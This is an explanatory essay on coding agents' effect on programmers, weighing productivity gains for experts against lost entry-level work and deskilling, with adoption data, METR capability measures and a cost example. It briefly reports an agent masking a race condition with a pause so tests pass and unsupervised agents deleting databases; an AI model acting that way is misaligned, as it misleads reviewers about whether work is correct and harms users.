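# Coding Agents and Programmers: Help for Experts, Lost Entry-Level Work, and the Balance for Society

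## What coding agents are and how they changed programmers' work

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task in several steps, which include searching the existing code, editing files, running the program and fixing errors. Programmers began using agents in large numbers in 2025, and by 2026 some experienced programmers had stopped writing code by hand altogether. People disagree about whether this is good for society. Some argue that good software is scarce, so a tool that lets experts build much more of it benefits nearly everyone. Others argue that agents take away the work that beginners used to learn from, weaken the skills of the programmers who remain and send the gains to a few people.

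### From request to release

Suppose a company sells bookkeeping software and its customers ask for a button that exports their invoices to a spreadsheet. Someone first has to decide whether the file should include cancelled invoices, and whether every employee may download it or only the accountant. Such decisions make up the specification. The team writes it down as an issue, an entry in a shared list of tasks, and a programmer takes the issue on.

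The programmer opens a branch, a separate copy of the code where unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else, and writes the export along with tests, which are small programs that check whether it works. The programmer saves the work in commits, bundles of related changes that the team can later reverse, and then opens a pull request to tell colleagues that the change is ready for code review. They read it, ask for corrections and eventually merge it into the main version of the program. The team packages that version as a release, with a number and a list of changes, and customers get the export button. Maintenance continues for as long as anyone uses the export. A customer with 40,000 invoices may find that it freezes, or a tax rule may change and make the columns wrong.

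Programmers spend less of their time writing code than outsiders tend to assume. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) cite a 2019 paper that summarized earlier studies, in which developers spent anywhere from 9% to 61% of their time coding. The wide range suggests that the studies counted different things as coding, but even the highest figure leaves more than a third of developers' time for other work.

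Beginners usually started in the middle of the process, with small issues that somebody else had already specified, such as a wrong label, a missing test or a bug whose cause a colleague could guess. These jobs were often worth little to the company in themselves, but to change one line in a program of half a million, a newcomer had to find it, and learned along the way how the parts fit together. Newcomers also learned from failing tests what they had misunderstood, and reviewers explained why a change that works can still be a bad one. With time they took on the two ends of the process, deciding what to build and judging what others had built. Narayanan and Kapoor write that one of the most important lessons for junior engineers is that specification takes surprisingly long, and that teams that rush it run into trouble later.

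### Three generations of tools

Programmers first used AI in this process to write code, and its use has since spread to other steps. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) divide the tools into three generations.

Autocomplete tools came first. GitHub, where a large share of the world's programmers store and share code, launched Copilot in June 2022. As a programmer types, the tool uses the surrounding code to suggest what comes next, and the programmer accepts, edits or ignores the suggestion. After ChatGPT appeared that November, programmers also began copying code in and out of chatbots, and in September 2023 Copilot and the code editor Cursor added chat to the editing window.

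Agents that work beside the programmer followed in early 2025. The programmer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent finds the relevant files, changes several of them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The programmer watches, approves or rejects changes, and stays responsible for what goes into the code. Cursor and Copilot offer such agents inside the editor. Programmers can run Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex from a command line.

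Agents that work alone on an assigned task arrived a few months later. On May 19, 2025, GitHub introduced one that programmers can assign issues to, as they would to a colleague. The agent runs on a rented cloud machine, where it makes and tests its changes. It then opens a draft pull request and notifies the programmer that it is ready for review. Our bookkeeping firm could assign the invoice export in the morning and have a pull request waiting after lunch. The two kinds of agent overlap, since Codex and Claude Code can work either way, and they differ mostly in the size of the task and how closely anyone watches.

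Demirer and colleagues also set out how far along the process each generation reaches:

| Tool | Code and files | Commits and pull requests | Projects and releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Speeds up the programmer's own writing | No role | No role |
| Agent beside the programmer | Does the work, programmer checks it | Helps the programmer | No role |
| Agent working alone | Does the work, with or without a check | Does the work, with or without a check | No role |

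The empty column on the right matters because gains at the start of the process have to pass through the human stages at the end. In the same paper, commits rose 180% but releases rose only 30%. Vendors are extending agents to later stages of the process. At its conference in October 2026, GitHub showed a Copilot app that runs agents on several code collections in parallel (Constantin, *GitHub Universe*, 2026). It also showed automations that propose changes based on the results of their earlier runs, though developers still approve those changes.

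### What agents can do at the end of 2026

The best-known measure of coding agents' abilities comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks, records how long they take, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, so an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human two hours. The horizon refers to human working time, not the agent's running time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

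Early in 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year but by March thought that much too low, as *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* explains. Cotra also warned against taking the twelve-hour estimate literally, because METR's suite had so few long tasks that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a notice that the suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

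METR has since added much longer tasks, and on November 20 it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

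By December 2026, agents can often finish a software task that would take a skilled person more than a working day, provided the task is self-contained and clearly specified. METR's human testers came to each task with little or no background, and METR compares their position with that of a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project would be faster. The comparison with new hires is awkward for beginners, who were usually assigned small, clearly specified issues. But METR's testers had about five years of experience on average and were new only to the code.

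Real work is also messier than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of METR's horizon with data that OpenAI and Google have released on AI use inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the method, because the estimates were extrapolated from a broader index of model scores and the internal figures concern research work, where success is hard to define. Even so, the gap is large enough to make the length of the test tasks that an agent can complete a poor guide to how much of somebody's job it can do.

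### How fast programmers took them up

*Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports that 44% of developers in the site's yearly survey used AI tools in 2023 and 62% in 2024. Most of that use was autocomplete and chat. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) track the move to agents better in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, using records from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 AI models. They counted tokens, the fragments of text in which providers meter AI use, and singled out responses that end with the model calling an outside tool, for instance to run code or edit a file.

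| Month | Total tokens (trillions) | Share in responses that call a tool |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.2 | 0.3% |
| September 2025 | 21.4 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 21.5% |
| April 2026 | 91.2 | 53.9% |
| September 2026 | 483.3 | 76.8% |

The share stayed between 8.2% and 8.7% from June to September 2025. On September 29, Anthropic released version 2.0 of Claude Code, and the share has gone up every month since.

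These figures have limits, though none puts the direction of the trend in doubt. They come from one provider with about 2% of the world's token use, and its records do not include people who subscribe directly to ChatGPT or Claude. Coding made up only a third of the tokens in a sample from June to October 2026, and other agent tasks made up another third. Token counts also exaggerate how often people use agents, because an average coding request used about 61,000 tokens, while an average request outside coding and agent work used fewer than 10,000. By those averages, coding and agent tasks together made up roughly a quarter of requests but two thirds of tokens.

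GitHub's own counts show a similar trend. Agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and of more than 40%, or 110 million, in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub sells one of these agents. Pull requests are also only proposed changes, which reviewers may reject. The figures imply that pull requests begun without an agent grew too, from roughly 90 million in March to around 160 million in September, though some of those were probably unlabeled agent work.

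Coding agents have spread more slowly in old code with many users than in new projects. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of the repairs that agents' code needs after merging, cites an estimate that 22% to 29% of some 120,000 code collections on GitHub showed traces of agents in February 2026. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that agents were "already ubiquitous" in its sample of newly created projects and had built a large proportion of them almost entirely.

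### Help, replacement and vibe coding

Economists distinguish complementary use, in which AI helps a worker do a task, from automating use, in which AI does the task instead. Autocomplete is complementary, while agents mostly automate. Demirer and colleagues treat this automation as partial for as long as a person must check the result. In their model, the useful output of a stage is min(*a*, *φh*), where *a* is what the agent produces, *h* is the hours a person spends reviewing and *φ* is how much output that person can review in an hour. If a programmer can properly check three pull requests an hour and has two hours, the useful output is six pull requests, even if the agent has produced twenty. This limit disappears only when the work needs no review.

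The same agent can help one programmer and replace another. A senior programmer who has an agent build an invoice export gets more done that week, but the junior colleague who would otherwise have built it loses that work.

Programmers vary widely in how much they check an agent's work. James Russo, an engineering lead at the video company HeyGen, has not written code by hand for at least a year. Russo usually first sees the code in the pull request, but still reads every change and tests the result (*Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever*, 2026). At the other extreme is vibe coding, in which users tell the agent what to build but don't watch it work or read the code, perhaps because they lack the skill. Narayanan and Kapoor insist on distinguishing vibe coding from supervised work, but acknowledge that some cases fall in between. The consultancy Thoughtworks calls one such case "human-in-the-loop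 theater" in a piece of the same name. A person stays in the process and approves what the agent does, but the approval is a formality.

Narayanan and Kapoor also report figures from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions between coding agents and open-source developers. Only 44% of the code that agents produced ended up in the developers' commits, and vibe-coded commits introduced security holes at nine times the rate of commits written by people alone. The developers volunteered to have their sessions logged, so these figures may not hold for the whole profession, but they suggest that agents need substantial supervision. Simon Willison, a prominent developer cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, is mentally exhausted by eleven in the morning from supervising agents.

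The sides disagree about the effects of these changes. Does the extra code become software that people use, or does it sit waiting for review? If software gets cheaper, will demand for it grow enough to keep programmers in demand, and will that include experts once agents improve further? Have companies cut back on beginners because of agents or for other reasons? Can people who no longer write code still judge it, and can someone who never wrote much learn to? If companies stop hiring juniors, who will pay to train the next generation of reviewers? How will the gains be divided among software users, programmers, and the companies that own the models?

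## The case that coding agents do more good than harm

Optimists about coding agents put their case in different ways, but most versions rest on five premises:

1. People and organizations want far more good software than programmers can supply.
2. Agents make good software cheaper to produce.
3. When the price falls, buyers want much more of it.
4. Experts remain necessary, because someone has to decide what to build and answer for the result.
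5. Users gain more than displaced workers lose.

If all five hold, coding agents bring a net social benefit, meaning that the total gains to everyone they affect exceed the total losses. Some people could still end up much worse off.

### Seventy years of shortages

Warnings about a shortage of programmers are nearly as old as the job. In *Software as Labor Process*, the historians Ensmenger and Aspray trace them to a 1954 training conference. Speakers noted that the United States had only 2,000 mathematicians with doctorates in 1951 but already 2,000 to 4,000 computing jobs. By 1967, a widely quoted study counted 100,000 programmers and an immediate need for 50,000 more. Service bureaus in New York even gave programming work to inmates of Sing Sing prison and promised them permanent jobs on release.

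The comparison with mathematicians was a poor one, because later research found that a mathematics degree had little to do with performance as a programmer. Training more people didn't end the complaints either. One defense contractor alone trained 7,000 programmers and analysts between 1956 and 1961, yet a 1968 conference report on computer personnel described "growing hordes" of programmers without professional standards. In Ensmenger and Aspray's reading, employers were short of experienced, capable programmers but could not agree on who qualified as one.

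The "software crisis" of the late 1960s was also mostly about quality. In October 1968, NATO's science committee brought more than fifty specialists to Garmisch, Germany, and Naur and Randell (1969) published the discussions in *Software Engineering*. Participants worried about large systems that ran late, cost too much and failed. One saw no crisis in payroll or sorting programs, and another thought 99% of computers worked tolerably well. The mass distribution of software full of errors frightened the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, and more code would have made that problem worse.

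Haigh (2010), in *Crisis, What Crisis?*, notes that the phrase "software crisis" appears only in the editors' text, not in the participants' quoted remarks. The phrase first referred to operating systems and programming languages, and historians later applied it to all programming. *Fifty Years of Software Engineering*, a participant's retrospective, reports that packaged software, an industry that did not exist in 1968, has been very successful, while some large one-off systems still have the old problems.

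Later shortage figures have not been much better than the first ones. In 1997 the US Commerce Department announced a shortage of information technology workers, and the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, checked the evidence. Joyner (1998) presented its findings to Congress in *Information Technology*. The department had compared 95,000 new workers needed each year with 24,553 graduates in computing, but only about a quarter of the people in computing jobs had a computing degree. A trade association had estimated 190,000 unfilled jobs from a survey that only 14% of companies answered, and the survey gave too little information to tell whether employers offered high enough wages to attract qualified people. Pay in computer occupations had risen no faster than in other professions since 1983. Joyner stressed that none of this proved there was no shortage.

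Vacancies are weak evidence of a shortage. Where turnover is high and employers search for particular skills, many jobs will be empty at any moment even if there are enough qualified workers, according to the National Research Council's *Building a Workforce for the Information Economy* (2001). The more recent claims also come from interested parties. The market research firm IDC (2023) expected a global shortage of developers to last through the decade, in a press release that also forecast strong sales of tools for easing it. *The Developer Shortage Crisis Could Devastate The Tech Workforce* (Mattiazzi) cites an IDC prediction that the shortage would reach four million developers by 2025. That number is hard to interpret without knowing the wage at which those jobs would stay empty.

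### Why a wish list is not demand

Critics have a good reply to the premise that people want more software than they get. Anyone can list programs they would like for free, but such a list doesn't show that people would pay for them. The bookkeeping firm from the previous section may have 400 requests in its issue list, most of which no customer would pay for.

That reply shows that backlogs can't be used as evidence for the premise, but the premise requires less than critics suppose. It requires only that some buyers value a program at less than it costs now and more than it will cost with agents. Suppose a dental practice would pay up to $8,000 for a scheduling program that fits its two offices. If the program costs $40,000, the practice makes do with a spreadsheet. If agents bring the price down to $6,000, the practice buys the program and is $2,000 better off. A request worth only $50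 to the practice would stay in the backlog at either price.

Such buyers existed forty years ago. The computer scientist Fred Brooks described them in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). In 1960 a company that bought a $2 million computer was willing to spend another $250,000 on a custom payroll program. By the 1980s an office machine cost $50,000, and its buyer could not afford custom payroll software. At the same ratio of one to eight, that buyer would have paid about $6,250. Small organizations instead bought packaged software and changed their payroll procedures to fit it. The money they spent on this substitute is much better evidence of demand than a wish for custom software. But because the packages already work, these buyers would gain from agents only to the extent that a custom program improves on them.

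Optimists also point to internal projects that companies keep postponing, old public systems that agencies are afraid to replace, and security flaws that nobody has had time to fix. These are all plausible, and cheaper programming would help with some of them. A company will build a small internal tool once it costs less than the staff time it saves. For old systems and security flaws, people who understand the system may be what's scarce. In the late 1990s, the Computing Research Association found that demand varied widely even among programmers. Employers wanted people who knew COBOL, an old business language, to repair programs before the year 2000, and there may have been shortages in computer security, but there was no known demand for programmers in APL, another old language. An agent can write COBOL quickly, but someone still has to know why, say, a pension program written in 1983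 treats one group of widows differently, and whether the law still requires it.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest argument that experts will remain necessary. They divide software work into three layers: deciding (framing the problem, specifying what to build and planning), executing (design and writing the code) and delivering (including testing, verification, integration and maintenance). Programmers move back and forth between these layers during a project, and all three depend on a thorough understanding of the code and the business it serves. Agents have compressed the executing layer and left the other two largely unchanged.

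The idea goes back to Brooks, who divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties belong to the problem itself. For example, the rules for an invoice export have to cover cancelled invoices, foreign currencies and customers who changed their names, whatever language the programmer uses. Accidental difficulties come from the tools available at the time, such as an awkward programming language or a slow computer. Brooks thought the big improvements of the past had removed accidental difficulties, leaving fewer and fewer to remove.

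The share of effort that goes to accidental difficulties limits the gain. If that share is *a*, a tool that reduces the effort to zero raises output per programmer by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). A tenfold gain therefore requires accidental work to take up nine tenths of the total, and Brooks doubted that it did. Coding is not quite the same as accidental work, but the estimates of coding time in the previous section can illustrate the formula. If coding takes 9% of a developer's time, making it instant raises output by a factor of 1.1, and if it takes 61%, by a factor of 2.6. Brooks applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence, arguing that the hard part was "deciding what to say, not saying it".

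Brooks's argument also gives the optimists some support, because he considered rapid prototyping one of the promising ways to attack the essential part. Clients do not know exactly what they want, and he thought they could not know until they had tried some versions. Agents can produce versions quickly and easily. The bookkeeping firm can show its customers three working exports in a morning and let them argue about cancelled invoices with the files open. Agents may therefore shorten the deciding as well as the executing, and the gain could be larger than the three-layer model implies. That would also weaken the case that deciding will always need as much expert time as it does now.

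Narayanan and Kapoor expect the top layer to stay thick for a different reason. Once an agent can make a decision, every competitor's agent can too, so that decision no longer gives anyone an advantage and people turn to harder ones. On delivery, they argue that society can choose to keep humans accountable through norms, law and policy, even if agents become reliable enough to work alone. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who directs a machine that does the heavy lifting.

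The premise about experts is therefore partly a forecast and partly a proposal that companies may not follow if supervision costs them money. Narayanan and Kapoor think cases of badly supervised agents deleting databases make the news because they are unusual. But they call the lack of data on poor supervision one of the most critical gaps in the field, so it is hard to know how unusual such cases are.

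### Cheaper code and the demand for programmers

Optimists often use the Jevons paradox to explain how buyers respond to cheaper code. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper power. Simon Willison applied the idea to programming in a July 2024 post, collected in Willison (2026). He suggested that as code got cheaper, demand for custom software would grow massively and companies might need more engineers. As a comparison, he said that YouTube and TikTok had brought many new kinds of video without putting professional film crews out of work. He presented this future for software as a possibility, and in 2026 still called it a hope.

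Aaron Levie went further in December 2025, in a passage that Willison quotes, predicting that most AI use will go to work nobody does today, including software projects no one would have started and contracts no one would have reviewed. Levie co-founded Box, which sells businesses document storage and AI tools for working on their documents, so the company would profit if the prediction came true. GitLab, which sells a software development platform, made a similar prediction in May 2026 while announcing job cuts. Willison agreed but warned readers to be skeptical, since GitLab's business depends on the prediction and its share price had fallen by half in a year.

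Narayanan and Kapoor, as academics, have less at stake. They argue that farm machinery destroyed most agricultural jobs because people can eat only so much, whereas the amount of software has grown a millionfold and a modern car runs on something like a hundred million lines of code. This shows that any ceiling on the quantity of code is far off. It is weaker evidence of benefit, because someone has to maintain each line, and the millionth line in a car may be worth less to the driver than the first.

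More software also need not mean more programmers. In *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, Schmidt (2026) accepts that cheaper code will lead to much more software but expects fewer developers. More steam engines meant more jobs because each engine needed people to run it, but a restaurant owner who has an agent build a stock-keeping program hires nobody. The mechanism is sound, though the evidence is anecdotal. Schmidt, who coaches technology executives, also thinks that many companies lack good ideas rather than developers, and knows a freelancer who now handles six projects at once.

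Narayanan and Kapoor bet against ordinary people writing their own programs. The promoters of FORTRAN, COBOL and the database language SQL all hoped this would happen soon, and "It never happened". But it did happen once, at least in part, with spreadsheets. By 1986, according to Brooks, office workers routinely used them for many tasks that would earlier have required custom programs. The spreadsheet is therefore a fair precedent for both sides, as it took over a good deal of programmers' work, but programmers' jobs kept multiplying in the following decades.

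### Which premises the conclusion needs

The conclusion that society gains overall depends mainly on two of the five premises, that good software gets cheaper and that the gains exceed the losses. The premises about buyers' response to lower prices and the need for experts mostly determine how programmers fare. If buyers barely respond, more programmers will have to look for other work, but society can still benefit because it gets the same software with less labor and those programmers can do something else. If agents become good enough to replace the experts too, users might gain even more.

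Making code cheaper to produce does not necessarily make good software cheaper. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output or employment. With agents, code review became the bottleneck because reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. So the first three premises could all be true of code while the software people wanted stayed scarce.

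Agents also cost money to run. Hale (2026), in *Token discipline will not emerge through developer choice alone*, reports a forecast that spending on AI coding will overtake developers' salaries by 2028. Kobie (2026), in *Our most prolific engineers*, reports that managers at Amazon, where token use had surged, told engineers that not every task needs AI. High spending does not make software more expensive if output grows faster than spending, but a company that counts only the hours its programmers save will overestimate how much cheaper its software has become.

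The best argument that users gain more than workers lose is that software can be copied at almost no cost. Brooks observed that when *n* customers use a program, its developers are in effect *n* times as productive. If an improvement to a popular accounting package saves each of a million users ten minutes a year, the total is about 167,000 hours, or roughly what 80 full-time employees work in a year. Many improvements of that size would outweigh the harm to workers unless a lot of programmers were displaced.

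This argument is strongest for mass-market software, where there is the least unmet demand. Mass-market packages are the part of the industry that has done well since 1968, and new consumer apps compete for a limited supply of attention. Organizations that lack the software they need usually need something custom, and a custom program may have only one user. Schmidt has used AI to build a newsletter tool and an app for managing coaching clients, each for one user. Many small gains can add up to a large one, but each of these programs has to justify its own cost, including the cost of keeping it safe.

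Some losses also fall on people who are neither users nor displaced workers. If a clinic's homemade booking program leaks patient records, much of the harm falls on patients, who never chose the software. A full count has to include these losses, and it has to cover more than the next few years because the case for agents assumes a continuing supply of experts. Today's experts developed their judgment on small jobs that agents can now do. All five premises could hold for a decade while companies trained too few people to replace those experts.

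## The case that they shut newcomers out and weaken skills

Critics of coding agents can accept that the tools are useful and still think they unfairly harm some people. They make three claims. The displacement claim is that agents do the small, clearly specified tasks that used to justify hiring a beginner, so companies hire fewer beginners. The deskilling claim is that people who do get jobs learn less, because an agent does the work they would have practised on. The distribution claim is that agents benefit company owners, AI vendors and established experts but harm people who have not started their careers.

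Each claim can be true without the others. A company might hire half as many juniors but train them very well, or hire as many as before and give them no work to practise on. Owners could keep most of the gains even if hiring and training held up. McKinsey cites a March 2026 survey of roughly 1,500 executives and talent leaders in which nearly three times as many expected AI to increase entry-level hiring that year as expected a decrease. Yet a third of employers said AI had already reduced the tasks that juniors build their skills on. Software managers seem more pessimistic about hiring. LeadDev, which runs conferences for them, surveyed more than 880 engineering leaders in 2025, and 54% expected a long-term fall in junior positions, though only 18% expected fewer junior hires within a year.

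### Textbook knowledge and experience

Critics need to explain why the same tool would help senior programmers and hurt juniors. They usually distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from text, from tacit knowledge, which people gain only by practice. New graduates mostly have the codified kind. They can query a database or sort a list efficiently, but so can an AI model trained on textbooks and public code. Senior programmers also have tacit knowledge, such as which customer's accounts break whenever somebody changes the rounding.

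Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, points out in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* that the same task can be the expert part of one job and the inexpert part of another. Writing a correct database query may be the most expert thing a new graduate does at work. For a senior programmer it is routine, and handing it to an agent leaves more time for problems that need experience. The agent therefore competes with the graduate's skills and makes the senior's experience more valuable.

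Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, checked this idea against US payroll records. They scored each occupation's codified knowledge by required education and fields such as mathematics and law, and its tacit knowledge by required experience, on-the-job training and activities such as coaching. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations with more codified knowledge, and employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those with more tacit knowledge. When the economists control for an occupation's share of college graduates, the pattern for experienced workers holds, but the pattern for beginners is no longer statistically significant. This is partly because the codified score includes education, so the control removes much of what the score measures. Still, the result means that something else that hurt graduates' job prospects, such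 as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, could explain why beginners did worse.

Experience also matters for supervising agents. In *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, Russinovich and Hanselman describe a program that crashed because of a race condition, an error in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. The agent added a short pause, which can hide the crash in tests without removing its cause, so a beginner might well accept it. They write that agents give experienced programmers an "AI boost" and impose an "AI drag" on beginners, which tempts companies to "hire seniors, automate juniors". Both are senior engineers at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the claim that agents help experienced programmers, but not in the claim that they hinder beginners.

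Unwritten knowledge can be written down. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) reports interviews with 15 developers, most of whom had mentored juniors several times. They expected juniors to learn a team's unwritten standards as well as its documented ones, largely through code review. But teams now write such standards into instruction files for their agents. Newcomers can read those files too, but each rule also gives the agent a little of the knowledge that people used to gain through experience.

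### One feature, before and after agents

Junior developers traditionally start with bug fixes, small improvements and maintenance, according to LeadDev's *Why it sucks to be a junior developer right now* (2024). GitHub suggests nearly the same tasks for people trying out its agent, listing bugs, interface changes, tests and documentation. It advises programmers to consider keeping security work, ambiguous requests and changes that require deep knowledge of the business for themselves. A manager would give few of these to a newcomer. GitHub also lists "learning tasks", which developers do themselves to understand the code better, although someone has to pay for the time this takes.

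Suppose the bookkeeping firm wants to let its customers send recurring invoices. A senior programmer keeps the difficult parts, such as deciding what happens when a tax rate changes between two invoices. That leaves six small tasks, including a form for choosing dates, a confirmation email and some missing tests. The senior costs the firm $120 an hour, and a junior costs $50. These wages and the people's working times below are invented, but the agent's cost and speed are realistic. In June 2026 measurements listed by Amplifying, OpenAI's Codex averaged 7 to 9 minutes and $2.21 to $4.33 per task, depending on the setting.

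| Who does one small task | Junior's time | Senior's time | Agent's time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior alone | None | 4 hours | None | $480 |
| Junior, with the senior's help and review | 6 hours | 1 hour | None | $420 |
| Agent, with the senior's instructions and review | None | 45 minutes | 8 minutes | $93 |
| Junior directing the agent, with as much of the senior's time | 1 hour | 45 minutes | 8 minutes | $143 |

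Before agents, each task the senior gave to the junior saved the firm $60 and three hours of the senior's time, and the junior learned the code at no extra cost. Now, giving the same task to the junior costs $327 more than giving it to an agent, takes most of a day instead of about an hour, and uses 15 more minutes of the senior's time. A senior who gives four tasks to the agent and two to the junior in effect spends $654 on training, and the junior's practice on this feature still drops from 36 hours to 12.

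The invented numbers could be far off without changing the result. The junior would become the cheaper choice again only if the agent took up nearly three and a half hours of the senior's time per task. The agent's price hardly matters, because Anthropic reports that Claude Code costs companies an average of $150 to $250 per developer per month, which is less than one day of this junior's pay.

The example leaves out what the junior will be worth in five years, which may be far more than $654. But the junior may be working for somebody else by then. An engineer at the database company MongoDB recalls on emptysqua.re that many of the graduates the company hired left after a few years, but that their work as juniors was worth the investment. If agents do that work for less, the return on hiring a beginner depends on whether the beginner stays.

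Optimists can answer that juniors with agents will take on harder work. In the table, having a junior direct the agent is worthwhile once the senior needs to spend less than 20 minutes on each task. IBM is tripling its entry-level hiring on the theory that such juniors can do what used to be senior work, according to *AI has torched the market for junior programmers*. An MIT scientist writing in Fortune (2025) adds that less experienced workers benefit most from AI, which is hard to reconcile with the "AI drag". To settle the displacement claim, researchers would have to compare junior hiring at companies that adopted agents with hiring at similar companies that did not. They would also need to know how much review the juniors' work with agents requires.

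### Fewer jobs without layoffs

Companies can shut newcomers out without dismissing anyone. Suppose a company has 40 programmers, of whom four leave each year, and normally hires four graduates to replace them. If it stops hiring graduates, after three years it has 28 programmers, and twelve graduates have missed out on a job. Cheremukhin and Rincker, in *Climbing the employment ladder tough when bottom rung is broken*, list this kind of shrinking among the likely reasons why job changes by experienced workers no longer open positions at the bottom. They also find that firing has risen above its long-term trend in the US economy as a whole. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the employment shortfall among young workers in occupations exposed to AI to reduced hiring, and find no increase in separations in that group.

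Those twelve graduates do not appear in layoff statistics because they were never on a payroll. The official US definitions, in BLS's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey Data Definitions*, treat a layoff as a type of separation from a payroll. Unemployment figures by occupation miss them too. Atkinson and Yamco explain in *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* that the US household survey lists unemployed people under their most recent job. An unemployed computer science graduate who has only worked in a café would therefore count as a café worker.

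The overall unemployment rate would not show the problem either, because young workers in exposed occupations are such a small part of the labor force. Atkinson and Yamco calculate that even if every job lost in this group had added an unemployed person, the national rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points between November 2022 and September 2025. To detect a drop in entry-level hiring, researchers have to count new hires by age and occupation, or track which jobs graduates take.

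### How long a bad start lasts

Missing out on a first job would matter less if people caught up within a year or two. Economists have studied this by comparing people who entered the labor market in different US states and years. Their basic model is

*y* = *α* + *γₑ* + *βₑU* + *θₜ* + *λₛ* + *ε*

where *y* is a person's earnings, usually as a logarithm, *e* years after starting work, and *U* is the unemployment rate in that person's state in the year of entry. The constant is *α*, and *γₑ* captures the normal growth of earnings with experience. The terms *θₜ* and *λₛ* remove the national business cycle and lasting differences between states, and *ε* is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The values of *βₑ* then show how much of the initial damage remains after one year, five years or ten.

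von Wachter (2020), in *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults*, reviews the results. A typical recession, with a rise in unemployment of four to five points, lowers college graduates' earnings by about 10% at first, and the loss fades over roughly ten years. If it shrinks evenly, it adds up to about half a year's pay. High-school graduates lose about twice as much. Unlucky college graduates tend to start in less prestigious occupations and at smaller, lower-paying firms, and they recover partly by moving to better employers. They usually cannot claim unemployment insurance because they have not worked enough to qualify. Schwandt and von Wachter (2019), in *Unlucky Cohorts*, found that increases in government support only partly offset the losses.

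The damage may never fully disappear. Studies that von Wachter cites found that the earnings gap reopens in middle age and that people who started work in a recession die at higher rates from their late thirties on. An article published by the IMF (2020) estimates the loss for a middle-aged worker at about 1% of earnings.

These studies are about recessions, so they are an imperfect guide to the effect of agents. Recessions weaken most of the job market, while a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may still find it elsewhere. Lower wages also account for much of the loss after a recession, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues so far see no clear link between AI exposure and the starting pay of young people who do get jobs. But people recover from recessions by moving to employers that have started hiring again, and that may not happen if agents have taken over beginners' tasks for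 good. Changing fields can also have lasting effects. Economists who finish their doctorates in bad years are less likely to get academic jobs, and for many this permanently changes their careers.

### Less practice for those who get in

Deskilling would be a problem even if companies hired as many juniors as ever. Beginners used to spend about a decade having their code corrected before they became seniors, according to *AI has torched the market for junior programmers*. A junior who only approves an agent's code makes fewer mistakes to learn from, yet needs that experience to check the agent's work. Russinovich and Hanselman quote the business professor Ethan Mollick, who asks how people can learn to verify work in a field if AI keeps them from mastering it. Seniors can also lose skills they no longer use, but they had the chance to acquire them.

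Agents could also help people learn. Russinovich and Hanselman propose both a beginner mode, in which the assistant asks questions before it writes any code, and an experienced mentor for every three to five juniors. They accept that these juniors would reduce a team's output at first. The best evidence on deskilling would come from experiments that randomly assign beginners to work with or without agents, then test whether they can find errors without them. Short experiments can measure what people learn in an hour or a week, but seeing who becomes a good senior programmer would take years of follow-up.

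### Who keeps the savings

In the invoice example, the firm saves $327 on each task it moves from the junior to the agent, after paying the AI vendor about $3. Its owners keep that money unless competition forces them to lower prices or the senior negotiates a raise. The graduate the firm no longer hires gets none of it, except perhaps through lower prices as a customer. Building in Public's *Pulling Up the Ladder* (2026) describes a first job in Johannesburg that began a career of almost two decades in security and auditing. If AI had done the work of that job, the writer would have had no way into the industry. The essay also observes that the people best placed to discuss the problem mostly don't have to live with its consequences.

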